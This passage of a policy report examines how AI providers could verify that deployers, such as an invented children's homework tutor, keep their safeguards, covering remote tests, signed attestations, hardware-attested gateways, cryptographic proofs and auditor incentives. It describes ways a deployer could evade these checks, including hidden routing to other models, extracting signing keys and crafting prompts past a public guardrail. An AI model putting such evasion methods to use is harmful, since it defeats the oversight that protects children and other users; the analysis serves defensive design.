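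Product tests could reveal a serious problem without a visit. Between April and December 2020 the FDA tested alcohol-based hand sanitisers from Mexico and found that 84 per cent of its samples broke the rules. More than half contained dangerous levels of toxic ingredients such as methanol. In January 2021 the FDA told border staff that they could hold all such products from Mexico. A provider could test an AI tutor by talking to it, but the results would be much less clear than those of a chemical test.

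The FDA has kept its remote methods since the pandemic. In December 2022 Congress let the agency demand records from device makers and research sites as well. Under the FDA's final guidance of June 2025, live video is voluntary, and a remote assessment is not an inspection and does not replace one. Officials can use the assessment to decide which factory to visit first, or to shorten a visit by reading the records beforehand.

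The FDA still goes in person to watch production, take samples from the factory floor and follow up suspicions that records are false. In November 2022, inspectors visiting an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in India that made cancer drugs found bags full of torn-up quality records and learned that an employee had poured acid on others. On a video tour, the company could have kept the bags out of view, because it would have chosen where to point the camera. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories, many of which had previously had weeks to prepare.

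An auditor who doesn't visit misses less at an AI deployer than at a factory. Most of what an inspector would examine at the tutor company is on a screen, which an auditor can view remotely. A visit is most useful for checking what people are doing, such as whether the two reviewers exist, how busy they are and whether anyone is destroying files.

### Reports from users and researchers

Complaints from parents or employees can reveal things that neither the provider's traffic nor the deployer's records contain, such as what a toy said at bedtime or what a manager told staff to delete. But they are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because a popular product attracts more of them than an obscure one, competitors can invent complaints, and young children rarely complain. A complaint also may not identify the company responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the BBC tried repeatedly but could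 not establish who made one of the toys it investigated.

#### Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military

Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows that an outside report can change what a company finds in its own records. The Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and press reports linked the company's technology to harm to civilians in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported on an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

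On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* adds that, according to intelligence sources, the military had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. The first review had not found this kind of use. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review.

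Microsoft again did not open the customer's files. Smith (2025), the company's president, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September Microsoft disabled those services for the unit. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

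Many of those business records presumably existed in May too, but by August the reviewers had a precise allegation to check them against. A storage bill can't prove that the files contain phone calls, but it can make a specific claim much more or less believable. A provider could investigate a deployer with zero data retention in the same way. If a parent complains that an AI tutor talked to a child about self-harm at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, the provider can at least check whether the deployer sent requests at that hour and whether a classifier flagged any of them.

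Microsoft's first review also relied heavily on interviews with its own employees, who may have reasons to protect a large customer. An AI provider that asks its sales staff about a valuable deployer has the same problem. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, Microsoft later sent a team from abroad to investigate its Israeli branch's relationship with the security establishment, and the findings led to the branch head's departure.

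### What stays hidden

A provider that used all these methods together would still have large gaps in what it knew about a deployer.

| What the provider can't see | Why | Closest remote check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human reviewer really reads the output | A careful approval and a careless one can leave the same log entry | Planted errors, and live discussion of cases that the auditor picks |
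| Filters and screens outside the API | They run on the deployer's servers or in its app | Test conversations, and a shared screen |
| Other models in the product | Their traffic goes to another company or stays on the deployer's computers | Comparing test conversations with the requests that reached the provider |
| Past conversations under zero data retention | The provider does not store them | Counts of flagged requests, the deployer's logs, and transcripts that testers keep |
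| Customers behind a reseller | They share the reseller's account | A separate identifier for each deployer, and test sentences that the provider can search for |

A deployer could send ordinary questions to a provider with strict rules and risky ones to a model it runs itself, so that the provider sees only the ordinary ones. To detect this, an auditor could put 300 questions to the deployer's AI tutor and ask the provider how many arrived. If only 240 did, the tutor handled the other 60 some other way. There may be an innocent reason, such as a filter that blocks rude questions before they reach any model, so the auditor would check which questions were missing. Hardware attestation can help identify the software that answers a request, but it can't show whether a person reads the output.

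Human review is the hardest duty to check because it takes place in the reviewer's head. A visit would be of limited help, since a clerk who normally clicks through four hundred cases an hour will read carefully while an inspector watches. The provider may learn more by planting cases that contain errors and seeing whether the clerk catches them, as long as the clerk can't tell the planted cases from real ones.

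A provider can require resellers by contract to label every request with a customer identifier and to keep a list of which company each identifier represents. This would help more than a better test. The provider would still have to trust the list, but it could spot-check it by buying a few products and searching for its test sentences.

### When a check is impossible

When a provider cannot complete a check, it has to decide how to treat a deployer that it has not shown to be at fault. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has long faced this problem with exports. It restricts the sale of sensitive goods abroad, and its officials visit foreign buyers to confirm that they are genuine and are using the goods as they said they would. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*, officials may be unable to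 complete a check because the buyer isn't at the address on the export documents, or because it cannot produce the goods or prove what happened to them.

BIS puts a company that it can't verify on its Unverified List. Exporters then can't supply that company under licence exceptions, which allow certain sales without a licence. The much harsher Entity List requires a licence for sales to listed companies. Being on the Unverified List is not a finding of guilt, and BIS acknowledged in a 2013 rule that officials sometimes can't complete a check for reasons unrelated to the company's cooperation.

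When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) couldn't complete checks in China, it was usually because the government had to agree to each visit. In October 2022 BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List and removed nine it had verified. It also made clear that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation could put a company on the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes this rule and an accompanying memorandum as a more aggressive response to blocked checks. Communications Daily's *BIS Unverified List* reports that a company can now move to the Entity List if BIS can't complete a check within 60 days.

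Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, predicted in Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings* (2022) that many Chinese companies would not take part in checks that met American standards. An agency official later said the policy had continued to improve Chinese cooperation, according to Communications Daily. Both may be right, because Nikakhtar also warned that the checks China authorises can lack transparency. When the host controls a visit, an inspector may learn no more than they would from a video call.

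An AI provider could adopt the separate status without copying the penalty for a government's refusal. If the tutor company could not produce its logs within 60 days, the provider would mark it "unverified" and, as after a failed retest, limit its account until an auditor had seen the evidence. A reseller that refused to identify its customers could lose the right to supply products for children but keep its other business. The provider could do this without accusing either company of breaking the rules, and a company would gain nothing by making itself impossible to check.

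## What attestation can prove about a deployer's system

A deployer can use an *attestation*, a signed claim about its system, to vouch for some of what a provider cannot see. In a *management attestation*, a person signs, usually a senior officer of the company. The claim can cover almost anything, including what staff do with a worrying conversation, but the signer may lie or be mistaken. In a *hardware attestation*, the signer is a chip, which is much harder to corrupt, but the claim covers only the software that the machine has loaded.

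### Statements signed by managers

The card industry's scheme relies on such signatures. The chief technology officer of HostedPCI, a company that handles card data for other businesses, signed its 2026 attestation on 15 April (HostedPCI, 2026). The signatory confirms that the assessment followed the card industry's instructions, that the report fairly represents the results, and that the company will maintain its safeguards at all times. An auditor can check the report against the assessor's records straight away, but nobody can confirm that the company maintained its safeguards throughout the coming year until that year is over.

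The US Defense Department attaches heavier consequences to a signed attestation. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, in force since November 2025, sets security standards for contractors. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), officials may not award or extend a covered contract unless the contractor has a current assessment and an affirmation that it still complies. A named "affirming official" signs the affirmation every year. According to the wording reproduced in Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says*, a misrepresentation may lead to criminal prosecution and to liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

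The Act allows damages of three times the government's loss. A-LIGN's *You're CMMC Certified* lists settlements of $8.4 million by Raytheon, $4.6 million by MorseCorp and $1.25 million by Penn State, each over claims about cybersecurity. A-LIGN sells compliance assessments, so it has an interest in alarming contractors. But Chopra (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, counts seven settlements for cybersecurity fraud in 2025. In one, a business settled over violations that a contractor had committed before the business bought it.

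According to Elevate Consult's *False Claims Act Liability*, a contractor is liable only if it knowingly misrepresented its security, so a data breach alone is not enough. The law counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so an official who signs without checking whether the claims are true can also be liable.

A false attestation to an AI provider would carry much lighter penalties for the signatory. The False Claims Act protects the government's money, so it would not normally cover a statement to Anthropic or OpenAI. The provider could sue for breach of contract or fraud, but its damages would depend on its loss, which would usually be small. If the company made the same false claim to parents, the Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deception. Otherwise the main penalty would be loss of access.

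A provider can at least ask for statements that are specific enough to be false. For example, an auditor can use the logs to test the statement "Between 1 September and 30 November, a trained employee read every flagged conversation within 24 hours", whereas "We take children's safety seriously" makes no commitment that could be tested. The contract could also require signatories to list what they checked before signing, so that they can't use ignorance as an excuse if a statement is false.

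### How a chip attests to software

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical specifications for the internet, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard. The *attester* is the machine that has to show what it is running, and the *verifier* examines the evidence. The *relying party* treats the machine as non-compliant until it receives the verifier's conclusion, then uses that conclusion to decide what the machine may do. A provider could act as both verifier and relying party.

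Before a program starts, the machine takes a *measurement* of it, normally a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the program's file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Machines can do this in layers, where code fixed in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control. A layer cannot hide changes to itself, because the layer below has already recorded its measurement.

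The attester sends the measurements as signed *evidence*. The signing key is stored in the hardware, where ordinary software cannot read it, and the manufacturer certifies the key. The verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements of approved software.

The verifier must also rule out a replay, in which a dishonest company saves valid evidence and sends it again after changing the program. The verifier therefore first sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable random number, which the attester must include in what it signs, so saved evidence will contain the wrong number. A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock.

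Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a passport. The verifier gives the attester a signed result, and the attester shows it to any relying party that asks. This would suit a tutor company that buys models from several providers, since a single verifier could examine its system for all of them.

### An attested gateway for the homework tutor

The company behind the invented homework tutor could use hardware attestation to show that the tutor's content filter is switched on. It would move the filter and the approved system prompt into a *gateway*, a small program that forwards its requests to the provider. The gateway would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter.

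1. An auditor reads the gateway's code, tests the filter and approves the system prompt. The provider adds the measurement of that exact version to its reference values.
2. The company starts the gateway on a rented cloud server, and the hardware measures the gateway as it loads. The gateway then creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
3. The provider sends a nonce.
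4. The hardware signs a message that contains the measurement, the nonce and the gateway's public key.
5. The provider checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it sent and that the measurement is on its list. If so, it accepts requests signed with the gateway's private key for the next hour, and then repeats the check.
6. When a pupil asks a question, the gateway adds the system prompt, signs the request and sends it. It filters the model's answer before passing it to the company's server.

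The keys prevent the company from running an approved gateway to produce valid evidence while sending its real requests from another program. If an employee deletes the filter to make the tutor faster, the altered gateway has to restart with new keys. Its measurement then matches nothing on the list, so the API rejects its requests.

The gateway also helps with two weaknesses of remote testing. The provider would know that the version the auditor tested is still running. To treat the auditor's accounts more strictly inside the gateway, the company would have to write that into the code, where the auditor might find it.

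The arrangement would also work with zero data retention. The gateway could sign daily counts of questions received, answers blocked and alerts sent to staff, without revealing any text. The provider could trust these counts more than the company's own logs because the auditor has read the program that produced them.

The main drawback is that every change needs approval. If the company discovers that the filter misses a new slang term for a drug, it cannot correct the filter until the provider accepts the new measurement. The provider could relax this a little, because a verifier can accept a range of values instead of requiring an exact match. If the gateway reported its strictness setting separately, the company could raise the setting without approval but not lower it.

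Providers would also have to do some engineering, because evidence often differs between manufacturers and common formats are recent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists one format for attestation claims that became a proposed standard in 2025, and two for verifiers' results that were still drafts in May 2026.

#### What a similar system cost

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the nearest equivalent in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an AI agent and its *guardrail*, a safety check on inputs and outputs, in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The attestation covers the guardrail and the program around it. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private, so users can confirm that the guardrail ran but can't see the developer's prompts.

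Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, altered the signed evidence, and replaced the response after the guardrail had approved it. The verifier detected the cheating in all 210 trials.

The protected environment slowed the guardrail and the agent by 25 to 38 per cent, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. On one set of test messages, producing and checking a reply took about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds without the protection. The larger server that the environment needs cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one, or about $1,700 a year if it runs continuously. The tutor might need several of these servers, but they would still cost much less than an audit priced like Google's early assessments.

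These figures don't include running the classifier that judged whether a message was safe. It ran on another company's servers, and the protected program called it through an API. The attestation therefore showed that the program had called the API, but the verifier had to trust the other company to run the right classifier. The tutor company could run the classifier inside the gateway instead, but a large classifier would need much more powerful hardware.

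### What valid evidence leaves open

Valid evidence shows that the approved gateway, unaltered, handled the requests it signed, but not how well the filter works. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the classifier recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of the messages it flagged were harmless. An attested filter with that record would let through nearly half of the unsafe messages, and the evidence would still be valid. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which used mathematical methods to search safety classifiers for gaps, found some in every classifier it examined.

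A deployer may also defeat its own filter. Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be public so that anyone can compute its measurement, but a malicious developer can then study it and write prompts that evade it. In the tutor's case, only the auditor and the provider need the reference value, so the filter's details could stay secret from the public, though not from the company if it wrote the filter.

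Most of the other gaps arise before a request enters the gateway or after the answer leaves it.

| Claim about the tutor | What the attestation shows | What else the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pupil's question passes through the gateway | Only that questions sent to this provider from this account do | A count of test questions that never arrived |
| The pupil saw the answer that the gateway released | Nothing, unless the gateway signs each answer | A test account that compares the signed answer with the screen |
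| The pupil is 14 | That the company's server sent the number 14 | An attempt to sign up with a false age |
| A parent consented | That the company's server sent a record marked "consent" | The original forms, and calls to some of the schools or parents |
| Staff acted on an alert about self-harm | That the gateway sent the alert | Logs, interviews and a signed statement from a manager |

A provider could close the first gap for its own model by refusing requests that bypass an approved gateway. The company could still send some questions to another provider or to a model of its own. *VeriRouter* (2026) presents a way to prove that software which chooses between models followed its stated rules. The method added about four seconds to each turn of a conversation, or a tenth of a second if the software chose only once per session. It would help with a company that admits to using several models,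 but not with one that hides a second route.

Some researchers want to attest to behaviour as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised task. That could work for an agent that should open only certain files. Such limits would be much harder to write for a tutor that has to comfort an unhappy child without giving bad advice.

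When a model helps make decisions about people, attestation can preserve what it recommended. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. The record links the original application, the text given to the model, the version of the model and scoring rules, and the result. A landlord's software could produce the same kind of record for each rental application. Nobody could later change the model's ranking to match a clerk's decision, so an auditor could work out how often the clerk disagreed with the model. Bicakci notes that attestation cannot show that an evaluation was fair or that people reviewed it carefully.

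### Secret tests in a protected environment

Attestation can also make the audit itself more trustworthy. A company that sees the test questions in advance can prepare for them, but it risks having its model or filter copied if it hands either over to the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit procedure for two sides that do not trust each other.

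The model's owner can first make a smaller version of the model inside a trusted execution environment, where the hardware attests that the smaller version came from the original. For the audit, the owner and the auditor each check the attestation of a new protected environment. The owner then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, another protected environment confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

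Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The tests measured general knowledge, the quality of summaries, and the toxicity of answers.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on the knowledge test |
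|---|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No protection, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No protection, 8 cores, same hourly price as the protected set-up | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no protection | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The protection roughly doubled the cost, because part of the server had to stay outside the protected area. Running without a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, added much more, and the Amazon system did not support GPUs. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the protected set-up costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Their summary reports 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected 4-core set-up.

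For an audit, speed matters more than price. Running 300 sessions of 10,000 tokens each on the protected set-up would cost only $174 but take about 19 days on one server, compared with just over four hours on the GPU. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in memory, which probably explains most of its lower score on the knowledge test. An audit of the compressed model is good evidence about the full version only if the two behave alike.

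Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the cost to as little as five times the normal figure, although such GPUs still could not split one model across several chips. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) have since built an attestation system that uses a protected GPU and covers training, testing and chat sessions. They report that it adds less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. This figure probably excludes the overhead of the protected hardware itself, because they set out to compare their system with the same hardware running without it.

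An AI provider could use this procedure to test the tutor company's filter. The company would load the filter, and the provider would load several thousand secret questions about sex, weapons and self-harm. Neither would see the other's material, so the company could not prepare the filter for the questions. The hash in the public log would also be the reference value for the gateway, so the company could not pass the test with a strict filter and then run a weaker one. The test would cover only the filter, not the finished tutor.

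### Cryptographic proofs

Hardware attestation requires trust in the company that made the chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead. The company running the model first publishes a *commitment* to it, a kind of fingerprint that stops the company from changing the model later. With each output, the company can then supply a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input, without revealing the model.

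Anyone can check such a proof quickly, but producing one is slow. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the time to produce one at 1,000 to 10,000 times the model's normal running time. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and the proof took 2.4 seconds to check. A model normally runs once for every token it writes. On that basis, *DiFR* (2025) estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days.

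Newer systems prove a whole answer at once and are much faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one of them proves up to 174 tokens a minute, though only for GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. They also list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single GPU. That claim comes from the company's blog and has not passed peer review. If independent tests confirm it, slowness will no longer be the main objection.

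Most of this research aims to protect customers from providers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), for example, is motivated by the concern that a provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises. A provider checking a deployer, by contrast, knows what its own model did and wants proof about the deployer's filter. Filters are often much smaller than the models they guard, which makes proofs about them more practical.

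Suppose the tutor's filter has 7 billion parameters and each proof takes 388 seconds. Proving one use of the filter in each of the tutor's 150,000 weekly sessions would keep about 96 machines running continuously. The provider could instead demand proofs for 300 randomly chosen sessions, which would take one machine about 32 hours. As with test conversations, a sample of that size would very probably expose a company that had skipped the filter in 1 per cent of sessions.

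The company would have to commit to its records of the whole week before it learned which 300 the provider wanted. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, show why the order matters. Their system divides a model's calculation into parts, commits to all of them and then proves only a selection of them. If the selection depends only on the company's own commitments, the company can falsify a part, see whether the selection includes it, and try again until it doesn't. On a small model, each attempt took about a hundredth of a second. The random choice therefore has to come from outside the company, as the nonce does in hardware attestation.

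Lim and Yong also show how much a partial proof can miss. In a run on a model with 70 billion parameters, they proved 5 of 163 parts, which took 21 minutes. The system always proves the first and last parts, so it chose only three at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 had been false, the system would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of selecting it. It would take 160 independent audits of the same falsehood to raise the chance of selecting it at least once to 95 per cent.

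The proofs also apply to a simplified version of the model, whose numbers are rounded to suit the mathematics. In a test on a smaller model, the simplified and original versions agreed on the most likely next token only about 85 per cent of the time. A provider would have to make sure that the filter in the proof was the one the pupils actually had.

Proofs can also cover test results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can certify that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and checking it took under half a second. The prototype used artificial inputs, so these results don't show how well any real model performed.

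All these methods need the company's cooperation, which a provider can demand in its contract. A company with something to hide can still refuse to produce a proof once it knows which session the provider has chosen. The provider would have to treat the refusal as a failed check, since otherwise a company could hide a violation by refusing.

*From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that compares answers from an unknown service with answers from a known model, without the service's cooperation. With ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a difference about 77 per cent of the time. A provider could try this on a toy suspected of using its model, but the toymaker's system prompt and filters would also change the answers, so a mismatch would prove little about which model the toy uses.

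### When the deployer owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some hardware protections. In their design, Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to keep out attackers with such access, while Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from those they claim their system can resist.

The risk is greater with deployers than with the usual customers of this technology. A hospital that rents a protected server wants to keep its records from the cloud company, which controls the machine but has little to gain from attacking it. With an attested gateway, the deployer itself might want to cheat. If the gateway runs on a computer in the deployer's office, the deployer can open the case and tamper with the hardware for as long as it likes. Birkholz and colleagues note that, for this reason, a verifier may trust a machine on its own premises but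 not one that somebody else owns.

A deployer that extracted the signing key could forge evidence for a gateway that did not exist, and the signature, nonce and measurement would all pass verification. If the provider had reduced its other checks because of that evidence, it would be worse off than with no attestation. The manufacturer could revoke the key, but only after someone discovered the theft.

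A provider can avoid most of this by accepting evidence only from machines that the deployer rents in the data centres of approved cloud companies and cannot physically access. The provider then has to trust the cloud company to keep the deployer out. Large cloud companies have strong reasons to do so, because many of their customers depend on the same protection. The rule would not work for a toymaker whose filter runs inside the toy, since anyone can buy the toy and take it apart.

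Once the gateway has to run in somebody else's data centre, the provider could run the filter itself as part of its API. For an ordinary filter on sexual content, that would be cheaper and need no attestation. The gateway is worth the extra cost when the filter uses data the provider should not see, such as school records of which pupils have been at risk of self-harm, or when the company sends requests to several providers and wants one filter for all of them.

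## Whether auditors report what they find

An attested gateway is only as trustworthy as the auditor who approved its code. In tier 3 of the invented scheme, an outside firm also audits the homework tutor every year. In most tiered schemes, companies in the lower tiers assess themselves, and those in the upper tiers choose and pay their own auditors. Both a company assessing itself and an auditor that depends on the company for its fee have reason to be generous.

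Suppose the tutor's auditor charges $15,000 a year. If it reports that the answer filter fails in long sessions, the tutor company may hire another firm next year, and other deployers may hear that this auditor is strict. If it omits the fault, it keeps the client and loses nothing unless somebody finds out. An auditor whose clients only want a clean report can also skip the tests and charge less than an honest one.

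The EU's Digital Services Act lets the largest online platforms appoint their own auditors, subject to rules on independence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) doubts that PwC or EY would readily publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems while also auditing that company's accounts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) raises a similar concern that AI developers may pick auditors they expect to be favourable.

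The usual remedies are rules about the auditor's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that an auditor's pay not depend on its findings. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. A company can follow all of these rules and still choose the most lenient auditor available.

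### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and send a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

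Hardly anyone believed the factories' pollution audit reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

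Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009, at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
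- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, where the auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

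| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit according to auditors, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for soot and dust, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors who made up a figure seem to have preferred one just under the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), which would pass without standing out.

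The last row of the table shows that false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so an influx of more honest firms does not fully explain the fall. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive to.

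#### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the legal limit of 30, but many plants were far over the limit to begin with.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent over.

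The average also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can pocket the extra money if nobody checks the work, and even with checks, an auditor may go easy on clients if leniency wins the next contract.

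The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call both figures tentative. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### What factory auditors record

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite the fire as a reason to study auditors as well as factories.

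Their data came from one of the world's largest firms that check whether suppliers follow the codes of conduct set by international brands. The data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the results.

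| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |

Auditors who had worked longer at the auditing firm also tended to record more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count could reflect either better detection or a fussier auditor. Still, paying for an audit doesn't make a factory safer, so the effect of payment is hard to explain except by the auditor's incentives.

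That effect looks small beside the results from Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor the way a plant in Gujarat could. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay the fee.

#### Repeated and unannounced audits

Auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, 2.2 fewer at its third and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. The factories may have fixed their problems or learned what auditors look for. A provider that relaxes its checks after two clean audits, as in the invented scheme, should therefore send different auditors to the second one.

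Unannounced audits recorded only 0.2 more violations than those announced weeks ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Danish hospital trial also found that unannounced inspections detected no more problems than announced ones, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Australia has nevertheless made short-notice inspections compulsory for its hospitals.

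The case for unannounced audits is stronger for AI products than for factories. A factory needs time to install a fire exit, but a company that sells an AI tutor can change its system prompt in seconds and change it back after the audit. Unannounced test conversations also take almost no extra effort, whereas the people an auditor needs to see may be away during an unannounced visit.

Cooperation and training matter as well as strictness. In a second study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring signalled a cooperative approach and when the auditors were highly trained, and most when both were true. This gives some support to the scheme's rule that a fault does not count against a company that finds, reports and repairs it itself.

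### Remote audits and self-assessment

Even an honest auditor can miss breaches when working remotely. Preferred by Nature's *Prevalence and types of non-conformities identified in on-site vs remote audits* draws on more than 20,000 audits, conducted between 2018 and 2022, against the sustainability standards of the Forest Stewardship Council and the Rainforest Alliance. It reports that on-site audits found up to four times as many breaches as remote audits in each category it examined.

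This was not an experiment. If auditors tended to visit riskier sites and check safer ones from a desk, on-site audits would have found more breaches even if both methods worked equally well. Site visits also matter more for a forest than for an AI tutor, because an auditor at a desk can't see a felled tree or a worker's living quarters, while most of the evidence about the tutor is on a screen.

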